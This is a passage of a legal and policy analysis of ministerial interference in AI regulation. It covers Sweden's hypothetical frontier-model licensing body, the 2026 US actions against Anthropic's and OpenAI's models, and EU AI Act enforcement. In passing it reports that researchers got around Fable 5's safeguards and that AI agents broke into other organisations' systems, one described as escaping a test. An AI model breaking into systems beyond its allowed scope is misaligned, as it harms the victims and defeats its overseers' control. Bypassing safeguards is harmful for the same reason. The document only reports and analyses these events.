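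If Sweden could choose only one protection, the ban on dictating decisions would probably be better for a developer's pending case, and secure tenure would probably be better for a regulator that is stricter than the government likes. Both countries protect their central bank more than they protect an ordinary agency. Sweden bars others from determining the Riksbank's monetary policy decisions and allows members of its executive board to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job.

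### Money, goals and special assignments

Parliament approves funding for agencies every year, and the government's appropriation directions can divide an agency's money between its activities. According to the Government Offices of Sweden, agencies then report their results to the government, which uses the reports to prepare the next budget.

Goals in the directions can come fairly close to individual cases. In 2017 the government told Försäkringskassan to help keep sickness absence stable and low. Such a goal is lawful because it names nobody. But officials who know that ministers are watching the total might judge borderline claims more strictly, or more generously if the goal changes. The government can also give an agency special assignments during the year, as it did with Begler's. If it gave a licensing body two months to study whether safety reviews hold back Swedish start-ups, that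 could take the body's best testers away from the models waiting for review.

Extra money does not quickly improve an agency's work, though. In 2016 and 2017 the government used the directions to press the Migration Agency to decide asylum cases faster. The agency doubled its staff in 2016, but its forecast for the average waiting time in 2017 rose from 12 months to more than 15. Morgan Johansson, the migration minister for most of that period, told Konstitutionsutskottet that the main difficulty was finding qualified people, not a lack of money. A licensing body would have the same problem when recruiting people who can test frontier models. If one government cut the body's budget for testing staff, a later government that restored the money might need years to rebuild the team.

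Who appointed an agency's head also seems to affect the agency's budget. In a 2023 article, *Loyal Leaders, Affluent Agencies*, Dahlström and Holmgren of the University of Gothenburg compared appropriations and appointments between 1971 and 2014. Agencies systematically received more funding when the government that set the budget was from the same political side as the one that had appointed the head. A licensing body whose head stays on after a change of government might therefore lose some of its funding.

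### Half the testers and a higher threshold

In an example with invented numbers, a licensing body has 24 testers, and a full review occupies six of them for the whole 30 days. The body can review four models at a time, or about 48 a year, and developers submit 36 a year.

The government could narrow the licensing body's reviews without any minister commenting on a particular model. Suppose the body reviews 36 models a year. The government gets parliament to cut the testing budget, and the body has to let half its testers go, so it can complete only 24 full reviews a year. The next appropriation directions add a goal of national competitiveness. The government then issues an ordinance that raises the capability threshold for review, and 12 of the 36 models fall below it. The smaller staff can review the remaining 24, so the body meets every deadline and its annual report shows no queue. But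 a third of the models it used to test now reach the public without a review.

| Step | Is it lawful? | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the testing staff through the budget | Yes | Publish how many models it can test, and approve none that it has not assessed |
| Adding a goal of national competitiveness | Yes, as a goal for the body's general work | Ignore the goal in a licensing decision if the act allows only safety grounds |
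| Raising the threshold by ordinance | Yes, if the act lets the government set the threshold and the new level stays within the act | Refuse to apply the ordinance where it conflicts with the act |

The effect of the staff cut depends on what happens under the act when the agency misses a deadline. The act assumed here forbids release without approval, so developers would have to wait and would have a strong reason to lobby for more testers or a higher threshold. If 30 days without a decision counted as approval, the same cut would let untested models onto the market, and developers would have no reason to object.

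The competitiveness goal could lawfully lead the body to write clearer guidance, answer questions faster or help small companies prepare their applications. It could not change whether a model counts as safe under the act. But if the act required the body to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, the goal might well decide a close case, and that would be hard to call unlawful.

The body has a legal defence of its own on the threshold. Under Chapter 12, Article 10 of the Instrument of Government, an agency, like a court, may not apply a provision that conflicts with the constitution or another superior rule, so it may not apply an ordinance that conflicts with an act. Nor may it apply a provision if the government disregarded a legal requirement in some important respect when making it. Until 2011, agencies and courts could set aside an act or an ordinance only if the error was manifest,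 but that condition no longer applies.

Whether an ordinance conflicts with the act depends on how parliament wrote the act. If the act lets the government choose the threshold, the body must apply the one in the ordinance, even if its specialists think it unwise. If the act itself fixes the threshold, the ordinance cannot raise it. The case is harder if the act requires review of every model "capable of substantially helping someone cause mass casualties" and lets the government issue more detailed rules. The government might then set a minimum test score for review, and the body might learn that a model below that score could help someone make a biological weapon. The body should refuse to apply the minimum to that model, because detailed rules cannot narrow a duty that the act imposes. The developer could appeal, and a court would make the final decision.

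This defence has a practical gap, because Article 10 applies when an agency has a matter to decide, and a developer whose model is below the threshold would not send in an application. The body might never learn what the model could do. The act should therefore let the body call in any model it has reason to think dangerous, regardless of the score threshold in the ordinance.

### What would protect the body, and at what cost

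Begler already had a fixed term. Under a 1998 policy, the government appoints new agency heads for six years and normally extends an appointment by no more than three. The possible extension gives a head a reason to stay on good terms with ministers, so a non-renewable six-year term would be better for a licensing body. It would also last longer than Sweden's four-year election cycle. The drawback is that a new government might have to keep a poor head for years or, if Holmgren's findings are a guide, might reorganise the body instead.

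Parliament could go further and allow removal only for listed reasons, such as serious misconduct, incapacity or repeated failure to carry out the act. The 2011 inquiry made a serious case against this kind of rule. It argued that the government must be able to replace a head who does the job badly, because Parliament holds the government responsible for the agencies, and that a judge should not second-guess a partly political assessment. The inquiry even wanted to abolish the right to sue over a transfer, but the government kept that right after several of the bodies it consulted objected, some citing the right to a fair trial. The majority in *Slaughter* similarly argued that voters need to know whom to blame. It added that agencies shielded from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, and so remain subject to politics.

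The pandemic gives this objection some force. If the head of the licensing body kept hesitating to suspend dangerous models, secure tenure would make it harder for the government to replace them. A reasonable compromise would keep the government's power to move the head but make the process slower and more public. The government would have to publish its reasons, and the head would stay until a court had ruled or the time to sue had passed. The rule would need an exception for serious misconduct and security risks. In January 2017 the government moved the head of the Transport Agency one day after telling her, while she was under investigation for a crime involving secret information. Few people would want a head in that position to stay on during a lawsuit.

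Försäkringskassan had a board with full responsibility for the agency, but it did not keep Begler in office. The board's chair told Aftonbladet that she could not recall the ministry's leadership raising the cooperation problems. Strandhäll said that the chair had attended three of the meetings with the ministry, and that she had briefed the chair after a critical talk with Begler on 10 April. A board would give the licensing body more protection if its members decided the important licences themselves and their terms ended in different years, so that no government could replace most of them at once. Shared decisions would make it harder to say who was to blame for a bad approval, but publishing votes and dissents would reduce that problem. An official on call would still have to order any suspension needed within hours.

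Fees from developers could pay for testing and let capacity grow with the number of applications. The fee should be the same whether the body approves or refuses an application, since otherwise the body would earn more by being lenient. But a body that got most of its income from three or four companies would have reason to worry about losing one of them. Parliament would also have less reason to check each year whether the money was well spent. Fees would not fully protect the body from the government, which could still lower them by ordinance if the act allowed it, or tell the body to spend the income on something other than testing.

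None of these remedies would stop the government from raising the threshold. Gadinis proposes that an independent private board write the safety standards, as happens in accounting. Securities regulators there can veto who sits on the international board but have no other say over it. Swedish law would make this difficult, because the constitution lets parliament delegate the power to make binding rules to the government, agencies and municipalities but not to a private board. Parliament could instead require the government to publish the licensing body's opinion at least a month before any change to the threshold takes effect. This would not reduce accountability, since ministers would still decide, and it would give parliament time to object.

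## The United States in 2026: the Anthropic order and the release of GPT-5.6

No American agency licensed frontier models in 2026, and President Trump expressly avoided creating a licensing system in the order on AI security he signed in June. Yet within six weeks his administration had caused one company to switch off two models and another to delay the general release of a third. Cabinet members took part in both cases, and American law has nothing like Sweden's ban on ministerial interference.

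### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to show their models to the government early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose, receive the model. Taking part is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

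Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. A draft from May already ruled out licensing but allowed 90 days for review. PBS reported that Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

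Two clauses at the end of the order limit how far a developer can rely on section 3(c). One preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The other provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under section 3(c) alone.

The government also had reason to want more than a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that such a scheme leaves gaps if major developers don't take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

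### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that use it for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order did not give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or one other model. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to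 check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order came after a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to press reports cited in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown does not name the company, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. Amazon was also Anthropic's partner, since its cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. The report could still be accurate, but the episode shows how quickly one company could get another's product taken off the market by contacting the right officials.

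Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding, reported that several less capable models already on sale could produce the same results as those in the Amazon report. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, testers in Lutnick's own department considered the safeguards in place when he signed the order to be strong, though Anthropic does not say when they reached that view.

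Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. A 2018 act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

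Mayer Brown found both uses new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it. The department had never before used a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to impose a licence requirement for all foreigners. However, Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave some factual basis for the intelligence risk.

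On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable stayed offline. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again on 1 July.

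By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff, and computing power for government testing and research. Some of that built on existing cooperation, but Anthropic was not in a strong position to bargain while its main product was offline.

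Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did: Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked a federal court to annul the order and block its enforcement, arguing partly that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. The government lifted the controls within a week of the first press report of the suit, so the court had little time to rule while the order was still in effect.

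### GPT-5.6: a request and a disputed green light

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, then asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

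On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations that the government had approved. The company sent names to the government and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and wrote that it did not want this to become the "long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests on two web browsers, the strongest version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked.

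The technical review and the political talks took place at the same time. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent specialists who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they fixed problems that CAISI had found or met the wishes of a cabinet member.

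On 7 July a person familiar with the talks said that the administration had given OpenAI permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the wider launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had spoken of a green light from government leaders. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After 12 June, any developer knew that a refusal might lead to an export order. Fear of such an order can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, though,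 because OpenAI began cooperating before that date.

### The case for acting fast

A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software can help attackers exploit them before anyone has repaired them. An early version of Mythos had reportedly found flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Criminals or foreign spies might need only a few hours of access, and they would keep what they had learned even if the model was later switched off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, relates Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

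The case grew stronger after OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then reported three similar incidents with its own models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* severely criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

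An official who hears on a Friday afternoon that the safeguards on such a model have failed cannot wait for a full investigation. Lutnick had no statute written for AI models, so he used the power he had. This is a decent defence of the first few hours, but it is less convincing for the 18 days that the controls on Fable lasted, because the government could have used that time to give Anthropic written reasons and set an end date. Under the 72-hour suspension proposed earlier for the Swedish licensing body, officials would have had to justify a longer ban by Monday evening.

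The GPT-5.6 request did less harm than the Anthropic order. Only a small group was using the model at the time, the delay lasted 13 days, and the government used the time for testing. The delay was worthwhile if the tests found anything serious.

### The charge of arbitrary power

Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime for AI since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Critics mainly complain that a company cannot know what standard it must meet and has nowhere to appeal. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election and turns down its Democratic counterpart.

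Anthropic had particular reason to worry about favouritism because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to keep the military from using its models for fully automated killing and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted no such limits on lawful uses, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the litigation was ongoing in late June, according to HSF Kramer.

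Nobody has shown that the Pentagon dispute led to the export order. The administration lifted the controls while the dispute continued, and it also restrained OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. Both facts fit a security motive better than a punitive one, but Lutnick's letter gave so little reasoning that nobody outside the government could check the motive.

The executive order had promised a more regular process by 1 August. On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that there cannot be "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important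 technology. There is good reason to keep the NSA's hacking tests secret, since a published test could show attackers what to try, but that reason does not apply to who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can object.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the current arrangements with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. On the day of the order, Anthropic had also written that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

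### The American steps under a Swedish-style ban

The ban on ministerial interference would catch some of these steps but miss the ones that mattered most.

| What happened | Closest Swedish equivalent | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA director decides which models count as "covered" | An agency classifies a model for a voluntary scheme | Probably not, because the classification binds nobody |
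| CAISI tests a model | The licensing body tests a model before deciding | Only if an instruction about the test settles the result |
| Lutnick orders export licences | Ministers tell the export agency to require a licence | Yes |
| The same order | The government decides under an export power of its own | No |
| The White House asks OpenAI to limit a release | Ministers make the same request to a developer | No |
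| Officials comment on OpenAI's list of customers | Ministers tell the licensing body whom a licence may cover | Yes |

The ban would have helped most if a licensing body had approved Fable on 9 June and still had the power to suspend it. A minister who heard about Amazon's report three days later could lawfully have passed it to the body, and should have, but could not have told the body how to respond. The evidence would then have gone to people able to test it. They might well have suspended the model for a day or two anyway, since caution is reasonable when a warning is new, but they would have had to give reasons, and Anthropic could have appealed.

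CAISI had no such power to decide. It tested models, while Lutnick and the White House offices dealt with the companies. An equivalent Swedish testing centre would have little protection, since it would make no binding decisions. The government can also change such a centre's purpose. RUSI notes that the United States reorganised CAISI around national security. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, referred to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be the same centre under a new name.

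### A minister with a separate export power

In Sweden, Lutnick could not have signed the order alone, because at least five ministers must make a government decision together. The Inspectorate of Strategic Products, which the ban protects from ministerial interference, decides on ordinary licences for dual-use exports.

But the inspectorate would almost certainly have to refer a case involving a leading AI model to the government because of its special importance. Ministers could then refuse to let a developer offer its model abroad, even though the licensing body had approved its release. The approval would stand, and ministers would not be telling the licensing body how to decide. The developer could still sell the model to people in Sweden if it could keep everyone else from using it. Anthropic could not do that in an evening, and a Swedish developer probably couldn't either.

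Article 2 protects how an agency decides a case, but it does not shield the decision from other laws. It would stretch the wording too far to say that such an order determines the licensing body's decision because it removes most of the approval's value. A customs office, an environmental agency and a tax authority can all make a lawful business harder to run without interfering in each other's cases.

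The developer would have a better argument under the constitutional duty to be objective. If ministers had no real concern about foreign users and used an export law to overrule a safety judgement they disliked, the Supreme Administrative Court could find that they had used the power for the wrong purpose. But the court would probably defer considerably to ministers on national security, and its review could take far longer than the 18 days that Lutnick's controls lasted.

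Parliament could deal with this better in the licensing act. It could require ministers to get the licensing body's written opinion before restricting an approved model under any other law or, in an emergency, within three days after doing so. It could also make such a restriction expire after a few weeks unless the government renewed it and gave reasons. Ministers could still act on intelligence that the licensing body lacked, but they would have to explain themselves if the body's specialists disagreed.

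### A minister who calls the company

Swedish ministers could also have asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Article 2 governs how public authorities treat agencies, so it would not cover a minister's call to a company. In the Huawei case, Ericsson's chief executive wanted a minister to press the regulator, and the ban gave the minister a reason to refuse. It would not give a developer a reason to refuse a minister's request.

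Ministers would need to take more care while the licensing body was reviewing an application. If they persuaded a developer to add safeguards and the developer changed its application to match, the body would still be free to refuse it. A minister who then told the body that the government was satisfied with the model would be trying to influence a pending case, which most lawyers treat as a breach. Saying so at a joint press conference with the developer could have much the same effect without any message to the body. It might also be harder to criticise, since a majority of the Committee on the Constitution accepted a minister's public remarks about the sickness insurance rules in 2010.

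The weight of such a request depends on what ministers can do if the company refuses. American officials could point to the export order, even if they never did. Swedish ministers would have less to threaten with if only the licensing body could stop a model, although they could still offer public contracts and subsidies. Giving ministers a separate export power would therefore weaken the ban on ministerial interference, even if they never used it.

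A Swedish court might also treat a minister's "voluntary" clearance as a binding decision without legal basis if a company could not in practice release a model without it. Swedish law judges whether something is a decision by its content and purpose. The company would have to sue first, and Anthropic's choice to negotiate suggests that few developers would. Publishing every ministerial request to a developer, with security details removed, would probably help more, because competitors, customers and members of parliament could then object as well.

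### Regulators that the companies pay for

Since July 2026 both the administration and the companies have looked for something more predictable. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by American brokerage firms and regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

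Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, Bloomberg reported in an article that Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials drafted an executive order to set up a self-regulatory organisation, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

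The companies then went ahead on their own. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

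Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. As of late September, the companies planned no government oversight, had not set out any enforcement powers, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

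At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, committing to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but saw open questions. The commitment is voluntary and gives nobody the legal power to stop a release.

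A Swedish-style ban would not protect the Standards Authority, because Article 2 covers only administrative authorities and the Standards Authority would be a private organisation. In one respect it would need the ban less than an agency does, because the Swedish government has no general authority to give orders to a private body.

The greater danger would come from the companies that pay for the body, and Article 2 restrains only public authorities. A developer that threatened to withdraw its money over a bad test result would not be breaking the ban. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement with credit rating, where issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, a model that lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA reduces the problem by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an article for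 the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that such bodies are of limited use and that public authorities must still take the lead.

Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is now in the private sector, and outside testers see only what a developer allows them to see, so a public agency would struggle to get either the expertise or the access. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests using industry money for shared testing equipment and money from neutral sources for writing the safety standards. That seems sensible, since a developer gains little by paying for equipment that every evaluator uses, but could gain a great deal from a softer definition of "safe".

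Sweden's parliament could give such a body real power over releases. Parliament may not let a private organisation make binding rules, but Chapter 12, Article 4 of the Instrument of Government allows it to pass an act entrusting one with decisions in individual cases, including the exercise of public authority. As worded, Article 2 would still not cover those decisions, so the act would need its own ban on interference. That ban should forbid both ministers and the companies that fund the body to influence a pending case.

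A body under the SEC could also face indirect pressure from the White House. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably remove SEC commissioners at will, so a White House that wanted a model approved could pressure them instead of the body itself. Neither version would take away the Commerce Department's export power. Unless Congress or the courts limited that power, Lutnick could still send an order like the one of 12 June to a developer whose model had passed every test.

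## The EU AI Office and national AI authorities

The European Commission, the EU's executive, currently has more power over frontier models in Sweden than any Swedish agency does. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the Commission alone enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models. Swedish agencies supervise some of the products that other companies build on these models.

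A Swedish law requiring approval before a frontier AI model is released, like the one assumed for the licensing body, would probably conflict with the EU AI Act's common rules for putting such models on the EU market. Sweden might be able to justify the law on grounds of national security, which the Act leaves to the member states.

### What the Commission can do to a model

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission keeps its powers over AI models under Articles 88 to 94 and 101, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

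Under Article 91 the Commission may ask a provider for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Before any testing, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also ask for access to the model, including the source code.

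Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. But these articles don't let the Commission switch off a model directly, so a provider could keep it running and fight the fine in court.

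As the law is worded, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern before it may demand new safeguards, but it doesn't need one before it demands a recall. It would be odd if the harsher measure needed less evidence, and a court would probably require some. Providers also have a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission may skip this step in urgent cases.

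The July amendments also made the Commission the only supervisor of most AI systems that run on their developer's own model, such as some chatbots. For these systems, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for the company in the example. Critical infrastructure is one exception, so a Swedish agency would supervise an AI system that helps run the power grid even if one company had built both the system and the model.

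### Supervision after release

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not require developers to wait for the Commission's evaluation or approval before releasing a model, although Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act does require outside assessment of certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market, and the Commission is responsible for some of those assessments, but this requirement does not cover the models themselves.

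A model stays available while the Commission delays a decision, whereas a licensing body's delay keeps the model off the market. Someone who wanted to use political pressure to protect a developer would therefore only have to persuade the Commission to wait.

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September.

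On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). No fine or recall had been reported by then.

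Euronews questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never meant to test outside its own laboratory. The Commission could answer that an agent inside another company's computers is in the real world, whatever the developer intended. The Commission's answer fits the purpose of the rule better, though the developer's argument has reasonable support in the text.

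### Who decides in Brussels

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office's staff work in the Commission's department for digital policy, under the technology commissioner. The same department promotes European AI, so one commissioner is responsible for both the industry's growth and the supervision of its most dangerous products.

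Under the EU treaties, the Commission decides by a majority of its members, one from each of the 27 member states. It can authorise a single commissioner or a senior official to take routine decisions, and information requests would probably qualify. Recalling a leading American model would almost certainly be too sensitive to delegate. The commissioners for trade and industry would then each have a vote, and their departments would normally have commented on the draft. Nothing in the AI Act stops a trade commissioner from arguing that a recall should wait until tariff talks with Washington are over.

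In Swedish terms, a Commission decision about an AI model resembles one that parliament has reserved for the cabinet. Politicians make the decision themselves, so there is no separate authority whose judgement they could interfere with. The Commission's duty to act impartially and give reasons, and the possibility of court review, keep the safety question separate from trade policy. The EU courts can annul a decision if the Commission used a power for the wrong purpose. A developer could rely on this if the Commission recalled its model to gain an advantage in trade talks. But if the Commission left a dangerous model on the market to protect a trade deal, hardly anyone would have the right to sue.

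The EU treaties contain a rule that resembles the Swedish ban. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, and member states may not try to influence them in their work. A Swedish minister who called a commissioner to save a Swedish developer's model would breach that rule, but not the Swedish ban in Chapter 12, Article 2. The EU rule does not protect the AI Office's specialists from the commissioners.

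Among specialists, the members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office come closest to having such protection. The Commission selects them, but they must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and the article on alerts does not require anyone to publish them.

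### Why the Swedish ban does not bind the Commission

Article 2 protects Swedish administrative authorities, so it does not cover the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission gets its powers from the EU treaties, and Sweden's constitution lets parliament transfer decision-making to the EU. If Article 2 conflicted with EU law, EU law would take precedence. The EU's Court of Justice holds that this is true even when the conflicting rule is in a national constitution.

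The Commission can overrule a Swedish agency's decision in an individual case, which Swedish ministers may not do. For example, PTS, the telecoms agency that excluded Huawei, might ban an AI system from the Swedish market for breaching the AI Act. If another member state's authority objects, or the Commission considers the ban contrary to EU law, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. If it finds the ban unjustified, Sweden must withdraw it (Article 81).

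### Sweden's temporary authorities

Each member state must appoint authorities to supervise the AI systems that the Commission does not. A Swedish government inquiry, Utredningen om AI-förordningen (2025), proposed that the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) coordinate them. The disability rights federation Funktionsrätt Sverige (2026) wrote that eleven authorities would take part, and objected that the inquiry had made no proposals on handling complaints. The law firm Setterwalls (2025) expected a supplementary Swedish act to apply from 2 August 2026.

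The Swedish government assigned five agencies to serve as national competent authorities under the EU AI Act through its own decision of 4 June (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026).

| Agency | Main areas |
|---|---|
| PTS | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, and contact with the EU |
| Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) | Biometrics, policing, migration, courts and elections |
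| Financial Supervisory Authority | Creditworthiness, life and health insurance |
| Medical Products Agency | Medical devices |
| Swedac, the accreditation agency | Approving the bodies that assess AI systems |

The June decision made none of the Swedish agencies responsible for general-purpose models. Their assignment ends on 31 December 2026, and they need a new decision or an act to continue. The decision also sets no penalties, although the AI Act requires each member state to do so. The ban on ministerial interference allows the government to allocate work this way. But an agency has a weak basis for independence when its mandate lasts seven months and renewal depends on ministers.

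In July Regeringen (2026) also told the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Sweden's signals intelligence agency, to coordinate cybersecurity work related to new AI models. The assignment may help banks and power companies defend themselves against a dangerous model, but it does not authorize the centre to stop one.

If PTS learned that a frontier model was dangerous, its main option under the Act would be to ask the Commission to use its powers. When such a request concerns a chatbot or other system built by the model's own developer, the Commission has up to four months to tell PTS whether it will act, while the power-grid emergency described earlier required a suspension within hours.

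### The Court of Justice on complete independence

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law requires for data protection authorities, where the Court of Justice has interpreted "complete" strictly.

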